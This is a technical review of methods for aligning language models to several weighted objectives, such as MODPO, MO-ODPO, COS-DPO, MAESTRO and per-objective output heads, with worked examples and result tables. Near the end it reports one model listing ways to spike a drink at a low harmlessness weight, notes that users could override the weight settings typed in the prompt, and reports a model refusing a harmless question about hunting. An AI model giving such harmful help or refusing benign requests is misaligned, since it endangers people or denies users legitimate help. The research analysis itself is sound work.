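The language model itself has only one total for each response, as it would after ordinary DPO. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) similarly criticises both MODPO and multi-objective RLHF, which it says learn from a single combination of the rewards. MODPO improves on ordinary DPO because the developer has the weights and a separate score for every objective except one. In the drain example, the weights and the harmlessness difference of −1 leave only one possible value for helpfulness.

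However, the helpfulness estimate is what remains after subtraction, so it includes the errors of every margin reward model, anything the language model failed to learn, and any tendency it picked up in training, such as writing at greater length. If five objectives had equal weights and all four margin reward models were off by 0.5 in the same direction, the estimate would be off by 2.

A developer can measure helpfulness directly by training one more model with all the weight on helpfulness, which is ordinary DPO and needs no further labels. A full grid already includes this model. Its implicit reward difference on the drain pair should be 1.5, and the developer can check whether $0.6\times 1.5+0.4\times(-1)$ matches the 0.5 from the MODPO model. If the MODPO model's difference is 0.7 instead, it does not reflect the weights and rewards the developer thinks it does.

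## One model that takes the objective weights as input

A developer who wants to offer many balances of helpfulness and harmlessness can train one conditioned model instead of a grid of MODPO models. At every training step, the developer draws a weight vector $\mathbf{w}$ from a distribution $p$, passes it to the model along with the prompt, and computes the loss for those weights. Over many steps, training minimises

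$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}\sim p}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\mathbf{w}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,\mathbf{w})\big)\Big].$$

A flexible enough model would learn the best behaviour for each weight vector separately, because the loss at one weight vector does not depend on the model's behaviour at another. Real models use the same parameters for every weight vector, so improving the behaviour at one can worsen it at another, and the choice of $p$ affects which weight vectors the model handles well.

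An earlier form of the idea, controllable preference optimisation (CPO), used levels instead of weights. Guo, Cui and colleagues introduced it in 2024 as an extension of DPO. As *Which Preferences to Train On?* describes it, a CPO prompt includes the level wanted on each objective, and the model learns to meet those levels. A level is easier to check than a weight. If a user asks for honesty at level 4 and the response scores 2, the model has failed, whereas no particular score is correct for a weight of 0.6. But a user can ask for levels that no response could reach together, such as full marks for both detail and brevity. In *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) object that CPO needs a label or score on every objective for every training response, while most preference data for different objectives come in separate datasets.

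### MO-ODPO: ranking new responses by weighted reward

Gupta and colleagues avoid that requirement with multi-objective online DPO (MO-ODPO). "Online" means that the model writes new responses during training and reward models then label them. One training step works as follows.

1. Draw a weight vector from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces lists of non-negative numbers that sum to one, and round the weights to one decimal place.
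2. Write the weights in front of the prompt, for example "Helpfulness: 0.6, Harmlessness: 0.4".
3. Have the current model write two responses to the combined text.
4. Score both responses with a reward model for each objective. The reward models receive the original prompt without the weights.
5. Add up each response's scores using the weights, and label the response with the higher total as preferred.
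6. Update the model with the ordinary DPO loss on this pair, keeping the weights in the prompt.

MO-ODPO therefore mixes rewards rather than losses. At weights of 0.6 and 0.4, response A in the drain example scores 0.5 higher than B, so A is preferred. At 0.3 and 0.7, A scores 0.25 lower, so B is preferred. The model can fit both labels only if its output depends on the weights. It can learn this only from conflicting pairs like this one, because a response that is better on both objectives is preferred at every weighting.

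The label records which response won but not by how much. At weights of 0.6 and 0.4, response A wins every time, and the DPO loss on the pair keeps falling as the model's reward difference grows, so the difference never settles at 0.5. MO-ODPO's implicit reward therefore doesn't estimate the weighted reward as MODPO's does.

Mixing rewards should also let severe harm outweigh a gain in helpfulness, which loss weighting often prevents, but Gupta and colleagues limit this effect by rescaling each reward to run from roughly 0 to 1. With weights of 0.3 on harmlessness and 0.7 on helpfulness, the largest difference in harmlessness changes the mixed reward by only 0.3. A response that leads by more than 0.43 in helpfulness would therefore score higher however dangerous it was.

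They tested MO-ODPO with two sizes of PaLM 2, an older Google model. On Anthropic-HH the objectives were helpfulness and harmlessness. On TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts to summarise, they were the overall quality of the summary and its factual consistency with the post. The consistency reward favours short summaries and the quality reward favours full ones. Gupta and colleagues compared MO-ODPO with four other methods:

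- **Rewarded soups** train one model per objective with reinforcement learning and average their parameters.
- **Online DPO soups** do the same with online DPO.
- **Prompt-conditioned reinforcement learning** uses the same text prefix as MO-ODPO.
- **Rewards-in-Context** writes target reward values in the prompt and uses supervised fine-tuning.

The fronts show average rewards at 11 weightings, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. On both tasks and at both model sizes, MO-ODPO's front was better than that of every other method except online DPO soups. The soups reached higher rewards at the extremes, but MO-ODPO gave better compromises in between.

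The same reward models supplied the training labels and these scores, so Gupta and colleagues also had Gemini 1.0 Ultra judge 1,000 responses. They used weights of 0.8 and 0.2, then the reverse. A method won on a prompt if it was better on one objective and at least tied on the other. MO-ODPO's win rates were 3–15% higher than the other methods'. Its lead was smallest over prompt-conditioned reinforcement learning, which suggests much of the benefit comes from conditioning rather than DPO.

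Each result comes from one training run. Response length also explains part of MO-ODPO's lead. When Gupta and colleagues subtracted 0.002 from the reward for every token, the fronts moved much closer together, though MO-ODPO's stayed ahead. They limited responses to 128 tokens, so the penalty could reach about 0.26 on a reward scale of roughly 0 to 1.

MO-ODPO matched online DPO models trained separately for five fixed weightings, with 40% of the computing time. This is the most relevant comparison for a developer choosing between one model and many. MODPO also produced a strong front on Anthropic-HH but did poorly on TL;DR, perhaps because the datasets behind the two rewards are very different. This fits MODPO's limitation of applying its margin only on prompts from one objective's dataset, whereas MO-ODPO scores every response on both objectives.

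*Which Preferences to Train On?* could not reproduce the wide fronts with MO-ODPO. It trained only a LoRA adapter on Llama-2-7B, after searching over learning rates, $\beta$ and the Dirichlet setting. The model's scores barely spread out as the objective weights changed, and more training raised the scores without spreading them. The paper notes that Gupta and colleagues trained a larger model for longer and updated all its parameters, and that if the starting model's responses hardly differ along both objectives, changing the objective weights will rarely change which response wins.

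### COS-DPO: the weights as a learned prefix

*COS-DPO*, by Ren, Xiao and colleagues, mixes losses instead. At each step, it draws a weight vector from a Dirichlet distribution and trains the model on the weighted sum of the objectives' DPO losses. This requires no reward models, but in the paper's set-up every pair has a label for every objective. For any weights, the best fit is the same as for loss weighting. On the drain pair, it is 0.40 at weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the effect of severe harm has the same cap.

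The network takes the weights as numbers rather than text. Small trainable networks turn the weight vector into two matrices, whose product is a mask. The method multiplies this mask, entry by entry, with a block of eight trainable vectors and places the result, as a prefix, before the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens. A weight of 0.65 therefore gives a prefix between those for 0.6 and 0.7. MO-ODPO rounds the weights in training, so it never trains on 0.65.

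Ren and colleagues trained GPT-2 and a version of Alpaca-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF, using eight A100 GPUs. They compared the methods by hypervolume, the area between a front and a reference point chosen to be worse than every model on both objectives. A larger area is better. The times cover everything needed to produce a front of 11 weightings.

| Method | GPT-2: hypervolume | GPT-2: hours | Alpaca-7B: hypervolume | Alpaca-7B: hours |
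|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss weighting, 11 models | 0.177 | 4.2 | 0.169 | 26.2 |
| DPO soup | 0.184 | 0.8 | 0.143 | 4.8 |
| COS-DPO | 0.194 | 0.4 | 0.169 | 2.4 |

COS-DPO took about a tenth of the time of separate loss-weighted models and covered at least as much area (hypervolume). Ren and colleagues calculated the areas from the losses on each objective's labels, with a reference point of 1.1 for both. If these are ordinary DPO losses, the untrained reference model would have a loss of 0.69 on each objective and would already cover an area of 0.166. In that case, COS-DPO added almost nothing to the area on Alpaca-7B, and the soup did worse than no training. The losses also measure only how well the model ranks existing responses, not whether it writes different ones when the weights change.

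COS-DPO also lets a developer change $\beta$ after training. The loss depends only on $\beta$ times the change in log-probabilities, so multiplying $\beta$ by $c$ divides the best change by $c$:

$$\log\pi_{c\beta}(y\mid x,\mathbf{w})=\Big(1-\frac{1}{c}\Big)\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)+\frac{1}{c}\log\pi_{\beta}(y\mid x,\mathbf{w})+\text{constant}.$$

The constant depends on the prompt and the weights but not on the response. For the drain pair, a difference of 0.40 at $\beta=0.1$ multiplies the odds of A by $e^4$, about 55. Doubling $\beta$ reduces the factor to $e^2$, about 7.4, without further training. A user could therefore have one control for the balance between objectives and another for how far the model moves from the reference model. A second version of the method also takes a separate $\beta$ for each objective as input.

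Ren and colleagues demonstrated these controls on a web-search ranking task, where the model scores a fixed list of pages. They are harder to apply to text. Both models have to run for every response, and the formula is exact only for the probabilities of whole responses, so combining the two models' predictions token by token gives an approximation.

### Which weights to train on

The Dirichlet parameter $\alpha$ controls how often training uses extreme or balanced weights. With two objectives, the shares are as follows.

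| $\alpha$ | Both weights between 0.4 and 0.6 | One weight above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13% | 41% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 47% | 0.2% |

No value of $\alpha$ suits every pair of objectives. On Anthropic-HH, Gupta and colleagues found that a low $\alpha$ gave a model that could be helpful or harmless but could not balance the two, and that a higher value fixed this. But on TL;DR, a high $\alpha$ made the model write similar summaries at every weighting. Their best values were 1.0 for Anthropic-HH and 0.7 for TL;DR. *Which Preferences to Train On?* compared the three values in the table using reinforcement learning. A value of 5 was the best for harmlessness and helpfulness but the worst for humour and helpfulness.

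This may be because the extremes of harmlessness and helpfulness are easy to learn, since the model can refuse everything or answer everything, while a careful partial answer takes more training. The results for COS-DPO don't fit this explanation well, because Ren and colleagues got a wider front on PKU-SafeRLHF from smaller values of $\alpha$. However, they measured losses on labels, for which refusing is not an option.

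*Which Preferences to Train On?* proposes adjusting the distribution of weights during training. Its method, MAESTRO (October 2026), uses reinforcement learning rather than DPO and mixes rewards. The prompt begins with an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by a description of each objective. In each round, MAESTRO tries eight weight vectors, shifts the Dirichlet distribution towards those with the lowest weighted reward, and then trains the model on 64 prompts with weights from the new distribution.

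MAESTRO keeps a separate Dirichlet parameter $\alpha_i$ for each objective and updates it with

$$\alpha_i\leftarrow\alpha_i\,e^{-\eta g_i},\qquad g_i=\text{average over }j\text{ of }\;(R_j-\bar R)\big(\log w_{ij}-\mathbb{E}[\log w_i]\big).$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight on objective $i$ in trial $j$, $R_j$ is the weighted reward in that trial, and $\bar R$ is the average over the trials. The step size $\eta$ is 0.1 for two objectives. If both parameters are 1 and a trial with a weight of 0.9 on helpfulness scores 0.2 below average, that trial alone would raise the helpfulness parameter to 1.018 and lower the other to 0.974. The average training weight on helpfulness would rise from 0.5 to 0.511. For this update, MAESTRO replaces each reward with its approximate rank among the eight responses, so an objective can't dominate just because its scores cover a wider range.

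The weighted reward can be low even when more training at those weights would not help. Equal weights on two conflicting objectives usually give a lower total than putting all the weight on one, even for a perfect model. MAESTRO would then keep training on the balanced weights after the model had nothing left to learn there. A better target would be the gap between the model's reward and the best achievable reward, but finding the latter requires training a separate model for each weighting.

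Even so, MAESTRO did well on BeaverTails over five random seeds. Its hypervolume for harmlessness and helpfulness was 10.59, against 9.48 for the next best method, Bone Soups, a variant of rewarded soups. At the weighting where each method did worst, MAESTRO's weighted reward was 0.76 and Bone Soups' was 0.41. On summarisation the two methods' hypervolumes were almost equal, and MAESTRO came fourth of five on the worst-case measure, which its training is supposed to improve. The paper attributes this to how little trade-off the two summary objectives allow.

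*One Model for All* (2026) introduces multi-objective control (MOC), which uses reinforcement learning to train on a fixed list of 11 weight vectors in steps of 0.1. Like MAESTRO, MOC maximises a weighted mixture of rewards, but it adds a penalty when the average rewards are too far from the weights. It therefore treats a weight partly as a target level, as CPO does. An algorithm similar to MGDA balances the penalty against the weighted reward.

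The penalty can lower a reward as well as raise it. MOC normalises rewards so that an average response scores 1 and a response one standard deviation below average scores 0.5. With equal weights, the target for each objective is 0.5, so an average response exceeds both targets and is penalised. Penalising it makes sense if users want the proportions they asked for, but not if they want the best response for their weights.

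### Whether the model follows the weights

A conditioned model can ignore its weights, whereas separate models can't, because each one learns from a loss with its own weighting. In one example from Gupta and colleagues, the model trained with prompt-conditioned reinforcement learning summarised a Reddit post at weights of 0.8 and 0.2, then with the weights reversed. The two summaries were identical apart from one contraction and a stray fragment at the end. Long prompts may make this worse, since *Which Preferences to Train On?* suggests that the weight instruction competes with the rest of the text.

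The papers use different measures of how well a model responds to the objective weights. Gupta and colleagues rely on plots and a judge, and Ren and colleagues on hypervolume. MAESTRO's evaluation adds the average weighted reward, the lowest weighted reward, and the gap between the highest and lowest. MOC's evaluation uses hypervolume, the average distance between the points on the front, and Kendall's tau, which measures how closely the order of the model's rewards matches the order of the weights. Tau ranges from 1, when every pair of weightings is in the right order, to −1, when every pair is reversed.

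These measures can give conflicting results. The next table shows them for four imaginary models at 11 weightings, where $w$ is the weight on helpfulness. Each model's rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness add up to 2, and the reference point for hypervolume is zero for both rewards.

- **Ignores the weights:** both rewards are always 1.
- **Gradual:** helpfulness is $2w$ and harmlessness is $2-2w$.
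- **Reversed:** helpfulness is $2-2w$ and harmlessness is $2w$.
- **Switch:** the rewards are 0 and 2 when $w$ is below 0.5, and 2 and 0 otherwise.

| Measure | Ignores the weights | Gradual | Reversed | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Average weighted reward | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Lowest weighted reward | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Gap, highest to lowest (smaller is better) | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
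| Average distance between points | 0 | 1.13 | 1.13 | 1.54 |
| Kendall's tau | Undefined | 1 | −1 | 0.74 |

Hypervolume doesn't distinguish a model that follows the weights from one that does the opposite. The gap is smallest for the model that ignores the weights, which is why *Which Preferences to Train On?* warns against using the gap alone. The switch has the highest average reward and the widest spread, though it offers no compromise between the objectives. Kendall's tau detects the reversal, but it would also be 1 for a model whose rewards rose only slightly at each step.

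MOC's tau was 1.00 for both humour with helpfulness and harmlessness with helpfulness, while Rewards-in-Context scored 0.78 and 0.91. Separate reinforcement learning models also scored 1.00, but with only five models there were 10 pairs to order rather than 55. MOC's advantage was clearer in hypervolume, where it scored 14.2 on humour and helpfulness and 10.2 on harmlessness and helpfulness, compared with 6.7 and 9.3 for Rewards-in-Context.

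None of these measures tests whether equal steps in the weights produce equal changes in behaviour, and a perfect model would often fail such a test. Das and Dennis showed in 1997 that evenly spaced weights in a weighted sum can give very unevenly spaced points on the front. Suppose the best achievable rewards form a quarter circle with a radius of 1. Moving the weight on helpfulness from 0.4 to 0.5 would raise the helpfulness reward from 0.55 to 0.71, but moving it from 0.9 to 1 would raise the reward by only 0.006. If the front were a straight line, as in the table, the highest weighted sum would always be at one end, so the switch would be correct. A developer who sees a sudden jump should therefore try other training weights before concluding that the objectives cause it. On Anthropic-HH, changing $\alpha$ removed the jump, which showed that the training had caused it.

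Users may also ask for weights that weren't used in training. *One Model for All* tested MOC on four random sets of such weights and found no obvious loss of quality. This is a fairly easy test with two objectives, because any new weight is within 0.05 of one of the 11 used in training. With five objectives, steps of 0.1 give 1,001 combinations, so most requests would be further from any combination used often in training. MAESTRO passed a harder test. After training on one pair of objectives, the model received instructions for another pair, and its rewards covered a range four to five times as wide as the untrained model's, which suggests that it had learned to follow stated weights in general.

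Changing the weights can also change a model's scores as intended on the reward models used in training, without changing its responses in the way users want. When *Which Preferences to Train On?* scored the same responses with new reward models, MAESTRO stayed ahead, but the Pareto front for Rewards-in-Context collapsed.

### What the weights tell a user

Users of a conditioned model can see the weights and change them for each question, which gives them more control than any of the designs above. But developers may not want to give users the full range of weights. In one of Gupta and colleagues' examples, a user asks how to spike someone's drink. At a harmlessness weight of 0.8, the MO-ODPO model refuses, but at 0.2 it lists methods while warning that this is dangerous and potentially criminal. If the weights are plain text in the prompt, a user might also override the developer's setting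 by typing another one in the same format. This would not work with COS-DPO, because its prefix doesn't come from text.

A weight is an instruction to the model, so "be 80% harmless" does not mean that four in five responses will be safe, or that a response would score 80% in a safety test. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that weights can guide a response but cannot guarantee the outcome. The weights also refer to the objectives as the reward models measure them. With all the weight on harmlessness, the MAESTRO model refused to say which animals people can hunt for fun. With equal weights, it listed deer, ducks and other game and advised checking local laws. The refusal scores well on harmlessness, but many users would not consider the list harmful.

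The same parameters produce helpful and harmless behaviour, so no part of the network belongs to a particular objective. Even COS-DPO's prefix depends on all the objective weights. If a model is less harmless than expected at a weight of 0.4, the developer has no harmlessness component to inspect or correct. With MO-ODPO, they can at least check the reward models that labelled the training pairs.

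A developer can still get separate scores from COS-DPO by changing the weights. With all the weight on helpfulness, its loss is the ordinary DPO loss on helpfulness labels, so the implicit reward difference on the drain pair should be 1.5. With all the weight on harmlessness, it should be −1. One model can therefore provide both scores, which would otherwise require two models, as long as its training included enough extreme weights. At $\alpha=5$, training would almost never include them. Changing the weights in MO-ODPO would show which response the model prefers on each objective, but not by how much, because its labels record only the winner. With either method, the results describe the model at the extreme weights, and the developer would need a separate test to find out whether they explain its behaviour at 0.6 and 0.4.

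## A separate output head or adapter for each objective

A developer who wants to inspect or correct a harmlessness component separately can give each objective its own parameters. In *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) do this in the network's last layer. Their method, multi-action-head DPO (MAH-DPO), trains one shared model, called the backbone, with an output head for each objective.

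### One backbone, several heads

A language model chooses each token in two stages. The backbone turns the prompt and the text so far into a hidden state $h$, a list of a few thousand numbers. The output head, a matrix $W$, then turns $h$ into one score per token in the vocabulary. These scores are called logits, and a softmax converts them into probabilities. In MAH-DPO each objective $i$ has its own matrix:

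$$z_i=W_i^{\top}h,\qquad \pi_i=\mathrm{softmax}(z_i).$$

All the heads start as copies of the original head, with a little random noise added to make them differ. Each training pair has a label for one objective and passes through that objective's head only. A pair with labels for both helpfulness and honesty counts as two examples. The loss is a weighted sum of ordinary DPO losses, $\mathcal{L}=\sum_i a_i\,\mathcal{L}_i(\theta_b,W_i)$, where $\theta_b$ stands for the backbone's parameters. Its gradients are

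$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial W_i}=a_i\,\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_i}{\partial W_i},\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\theta_b}=\sum_i a_i\,\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_i}{\partial\theta_b}.$$

The honesty head therefore learns only from honesty labels, while the backbone learns from the labels for every objective. Training the backbone this way is equivalent to loss weighting and has the same gradient conflicts.

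Separate heads let the model learn a different reward difference for each objective instead of a single compromise. On the drain pair, loss weighting with one head settles at a difference of 0.40, whereas with two heads the helpfulness difference can reach 1.5 and the harmlessness difference −1, because each head has to fit only its own labels. A developer can then read both implicit rewards for every response after one pass through the backbone.

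An extra head is large for a single layer. Llama-3.1-8B has a hidden state of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so each head has about 525 million parameters, or 6.5% of the whole model. At 16 bits per parameter, it takes up 1.05 GB. Five objectives need four extra heads, which add 2.1 billion parameters. A rank-16 adapter on all the model's linear layers would have about 42 million parameters.

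Shen and colleagues found that adding a second head to Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size, increased memory use from 14.57 to 15.61 GB and the average response time from 9.26 to 10.46 seconds.

### Results on three tasks

No one labelled the training pairs by hand. For mathematics, the researchers had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write up to 30 solutions to each problem and checked the final answers automatically, which gave 5,574 pairs for accuracy. A larger Qwen model judged which solutions were engaging, which gave another 7,930 pairs. For tutoring in Python programming, trained reward models ranked candidate replies, which gave 1,000 pairs for each objective. The third task used GPT-4 scores from UltraFeedback, which gave 50,800 to 59,200 pairs each for helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness.

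The tables give averages and standard deviations over three runs. "Pooled DPO" is ordinary DPO trained on all the pairs together, and the last row gives results with the heads weighted equally.

| Model | Maths: accuracy | Maths: engagement | Tutoring: accuracy | Tutoring: engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.7107 ± 0.0090 | 0.5007 ± 0.0289 | 0.6560 ± 0.0035 | 0.3220 ± 0.0382 |
| Pooled DPO | 0.7253 ± 0.0050 | 0.7160 ± 0.0257 | 0.7040 ± 0.0053 | 0.4460 ± 0.0129 |
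| MODPO | 0.7280 ± 0.0072 | 0.7367 ± 0.0070 | 0.7047 ± 0.0117 | 0.3600 ± 0.0122 |
| Accuracy head | 0.7353 ± 0.0070 | 0.8667 ± 0.0092 | 0.7007 ± 0.0257 | 0.4447 ± 0.0012 |
| Engagement head | 0.7267 ± 0.0082 | 0.8840 ± 0.0058 | 0.6953 ± 0.0081 | 0.4480 ± 0.0231 |
| Both heads | 0.7247 ± 0.0117 | 0.8733 ± 0.0069 | 0.6893 ± 0.0070 | 0.4513 ± 0.0127 |

| Model (UltraFeedback) | Helpfulness | Honesty | Truthfulness |
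|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.5800 ± 0.0066 | 0.3042 ± 0.0066 | 0.1888 ± 0.0028 |
| Pooled DPO | 0.6043 ± 0.0075 | 0.3055 ± 0.0100 | 0.2014 ± 0.0098 |
| DPO soup | 0.6128 ± 0.0013 | 0.3217 ± 0.0052 | 0.2153 ± 0.0041 |
| MODPO | 0.6175 ± 0.0017 | 0.3477 ± 0.0013 | 0.2325 ± 0.0033 |
| Helpfulness head | 0.6309 ± 0.0045 | 0.3465 ± 0.0070 | 0.2239 ± 0.0098 |
| Honesty head | 0.6257 ± 0.0054 | 0.3516 ± 0.0078 | 0.2303 ± 0.0051 |
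| Truthfulness head | 0.6257 ± 0.0010 | 0.3461 ± 0.0031 | 0.2286 ± 0.0058 |
| All three heads | 0.6389 ± 0.0035 | 0.3687 ± 0.0038 | 0.2478 ± 0.0074 |

MAH-DPO's best result was on engagement in mathematics, where it beat MODPO by about 0.14 with no clear loss of accuracy. On UltraFeedback, the three heads together had the highest score on every objective. On tutoring, MAH-DPO had no advantage over pooled DPO. Its combined heads were 0.015 less accurate, and the difference in engagement was within the noise.

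The engagement gain in mathematics is probably smaller than the Qwen judge's ratings suggest. Qwen models also labelled the training pairs. When three people rated solutions to 100 of the problems, the share that a majority found engaging rose from 64% before training to 87% after, a gain of 23 points. The Qwen judge's ratings of the same problems gave a gain of 39 points. GPT-4o's ratings of a larger set gave a gain of 12.6 points, though it already rated 84.2% of the untrained model's solutions as engaging. A developer could also get part of the gain by prompting alone. In a related test, asking the untrained model for intuitive explanations and relatable examples raised its engagement score from 0.51 to 0.70.

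### How far the heads specialise

If the heads had specialised, each should have beaten the others on its own objective. But on UltraFeedback, the truthfulness head scored 0.2286 on truthfulness, and the honesty head scored 0.2303 on the same objective. The difference is well within the noise, and both scores are far above the untrained model's 0.1888. The next table shows the gains over the untrained model for every objective.

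| Objective | Gain with its own head | Gain with the other heads |
|---|---|---|
| Maths: accuracy | 0.0246 | 0.0160 |
| Maths: engagement | 0.3833 | 0.3660 |
| Tutoring: accuracy | 0.0447 | 0.0393 |
| Tutoring: engagement | 0.1260 | 0.1227 |
| Helpfulness | 0.0509 | 0.0457 and 0.0457 |
| Honesty | 0.0474 | 0.0423 and 0.0419 |
| Truthfulness | 0.0398 | 0.0351 and 0.0415 |

In mathematics, the accuracy head was trained without engagement labels but still achieved 95% of the engagement head's gain in engagement. Supervised fine-tuning before DPO, which both heads shared, accounts for only 0.09 of that gain. The rest probably came through the backbone, unless the correct solutions in the accuracy pairs also tended to be more engaging.

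Shen and colleagues interpret their results differently, describing the heads as disentangled and reporting that changing their weights gives smooth control. In mathematics, however, moving all the weight from accuracy to engagement raised engagement only from 0.867 to 0.884. Accuracy fell from 0.735 to 0.727, about one standard deviation. On UltraFeedback, a mixture of only the helpfulness and honesty heads scored 0.2455 on truthfulness, higher than the truthfulness head alone.

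The best evidence for specialisation comes from an experiment with conflicting labels. Scores for UltraFeedback's objectives mostly agree, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.74, so similar heads are not surprising. Shen and colleagues therefore selected 7,500 pairs in which one response was preferred for helpfulness and the other for honesty.

| Model | Helpfulness | Honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.5800 ± 0.0066 | 0.3042 ± 0.0066 |
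| Pooled DPO | 0.3397 ± 0.0084 | 0.0734 ± 0.0023 |
| MODPO | 0.6125 ± 0.0037 | 0.3386 ± 0.0028 |
| DPO soup | 0.6071 ± 0.0042 | 0.3495 ± 0.0014 |
| Helpfulness head | 0.6201 ± 0.0027 | 0.3503 ± 0.0036 |
| Honesty head | 0.6047 ± 0.0074 | 0.3602 ± 0.0041 |
| Both heads | 0.6123 ± 0.0095 | 0.3527 ± 0.0104 |

Each head now scores highest on its own objective, by 0.015 for helpfulness and 0.010 for honesty. Both differences are larger than the noise, so the heads specialised somewhat. But the helpfulness head still achieved 82% of the honesty head's gain in honesty.

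Conflicting labels alone should not have reduced the pooled DPO model's honesty from 0.30 to 0.07 in this experiment. If half the labels favour one response and half the other, the best fit is a probability of 50% for each, which would leave the model close to where it started. Training may have been unstable, so the drop is weak evidence that separate heads help.

Two examples that the researchers picked as illustrations show what specialisation might look like. In the first, the model was asked for a script to find credit card numbers in files. The helpfulness head produced a script that printed the numbers on the screen, while the honesty head produced one that recorded only the file paths, along with a warning against storing the numbers. In the second, the model was asked what Real Madrid's president thought about Ronaldo's contract. The helpfulness head's answer included speculation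 about the player's future, while the honesty head's answer kept to the passage provided.

Some of the difference between heads may also be left over from the initial random noise. For UltraFeedback, the noise had a scale of 0.005, and training took about 1,400 steps at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$. Common optimisers such as Adam change each weight by at most roughly the learning rate per step, so training could have moved any one weight by only about 0.0007. If 0.005 is the standard deviation of the noise, most individual weights would differ between two heads mainly because of that noise. Training can still have a larger effect on the output, because it changes many weights in a coordinated way, while the effects of random changes partly cancel.

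This could explain an odd result on UltraFeedback, where every mixture of heads tested beat every single head on all three objectives. Averaging several noisy copies of a head would reduce the noise even if the copies had learned the same thing. The mathematics experiment used a fifth as much noise, and mixtures there had no such advantage. A developer could test this explanation by training three heads on the same objective and checking whether their average also beats each one.

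A model with five heads, trained on the mathematics and UltraFeedback objectives together, improved on the untrained model in all five objectives. The gains ranged from about 0.006 for helpfulness and honesty to 0.36 for engagement. This suggests that adding heads does not necessarily make training fail, but the results do not include separate scores for the heads, so they do not show whether each head specialised.

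### Steering from outside the model

Shen and colleagues also steered models with process reward models, which score a partial response. At each step, the language model generates several continuations and the process reward model selects one. This changed the scores far more than changing the weights on the heads did. On tutoring, the untrained model scored 0.713 for accuracy and 0.266 for engagement when guided for accuracy, and 0.651 and 0.466 when guided for engagement. The method needs extra computation to generate the continuations that are discarded.

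Guidance on one objective can also improve another, which the paper attributes to disentangled heads. But the untrained model, which has one head, showed the same effect. Guidance for helpfulness raised its honesty from 0.304 to 0.405 and its truthfulness from 0.190 to 0.279. Correlated reward models would explain this effect without disentangled heads.

### Averaging logits or probabilities

To write a response for a given weight vector, MAH-DPO averages the heads' logits:

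$$\pi_{\mathbf{w}}=\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_i w_i\,z_i\Big).$$

A logit is the logarithm of a token's probability plus a constant that is the same for every token. Taking a weighted average of logits is therefore equivalent to taking a weighted geometric mean of the probabilities, which means raising each probability to the power of its weight, multiplying the results and rescaling the products to sum to one.

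A developer could average the probabilities directly instead, but this would make it harder for one objective to block a dangerous token. Suppose the helpfulness head gives a token a probability of 0.9, the harmlessness head gives it 0.001, and the weights are equal. The ordinary average is 0.45, so the model would still choose the token almost half the time. For the geometric mean, treat all other tokens as one:

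$$\frac{\sqrt{0.9\times0.001}}{\sqrt{0.9\times0.001}+\sqrt{0.1\times0.999}}\approx0.09.$$

Averaging probabilities caps the influence of severe harm, as loss weighting does. With a weight of 0.6 on helpfulness, this token's probability could never fall below 0.54, whatever the harmlessness head gave it. The geometric mean has no such cap, but its near-veto also depends on the weights. With a weight of only 0.2 on harmlessness, the geometric mean would give the token a probability of 0.59, compared with 0.72 for the ordinary average. The near-veto could also let one badly trained head suppress a good token.

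Once the weights are fixed, logit averaging also lets a developer merge the heads into one. The heads are linear, so $\sum_i w_i W_i^{\top}h=\big(\sum_i w_i W_i\big)^{\top}h$. The merged head is of normal size and gives the same output without the extra memory and time. The developer can keep the separate heads elsewhere for inspection.

### Why the geometric mean matches a weighted reward

The geometric mean also has a theoretical justification, which Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, use to combine separate models. Suppose each model is optimal for its own reward, and all share a reference model and a value of $\beta$. Each then has the form $\pi_i\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(r_i/\beta)$. The weights sum to one, so

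$$\prod_i \pi_i(y\mid x)^{w_i}\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i w_i\,r_i(x,y)\Big).$$

The right-hand side is the optimal model for the weighted reward, which is also MODPO's target. In the drain example with $\beta=0.1$, the helpfulness model multiplies the odds of A against B by $e^{15}$ and the harmlessness model by $e^{-10}$. Raising these factors to the powers 0.6 and 0.4 and multiplying the results gives $e^{9}\times e^{-4}=e^{5}$, the same factor of 148 as training on the weighted reward.

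The models must use the same $\beta$, because if one model's $\beta$ were half the other's, its reward would count for twice its weight. They must also be close to optimal, because any errors in their rewards go into the total.

The formula applies to whole responses, but a model writes one token at a time. Suppose a reply to the drain question can begin with "Call" or "Pour", and both heads give each opening a probability of 50%. After "Call", their probabilities for the rest are identical. After "Pour", the helpfulness head gives 90% to a strong chemical and 10% to hot water, and the harmlessness head does the reverse. With equal weights, the geometric mean over whole responses gives 62.5% to the reply that begins with "Call". Taking the geometric mean token by token gives that reply only 50%. The token rule rescales the probabilities at every step, so it doesn't lower the chance of an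 opening after which the heads' probabilities differ.

Shi and colleagues' method, multi-objective decoding (MOD), uses the token rule and picks the highest-scoring token each time. Their theorem concerns a search over whole responses. For a suitable reward threshold, the highest-scoring response is also the most likely under the reference model among those that meet the threshold. They treat the token rule as an efficient approximation to that search.

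The DPO experiments used two models trained from Alpaca-7B on BeaverTails, one on labels for the better response and one on labels for the safer response. MOD's Pareto front was generally better than that of a parameter average of the two models and slightly worse than MODPO's, but MOD can use the same two models for every weighting. In a separate experiment with three objectives and models trained with reinforcement learning, MOD's overall reward at equal weights was 12.8% higher than that of parameter averaging.

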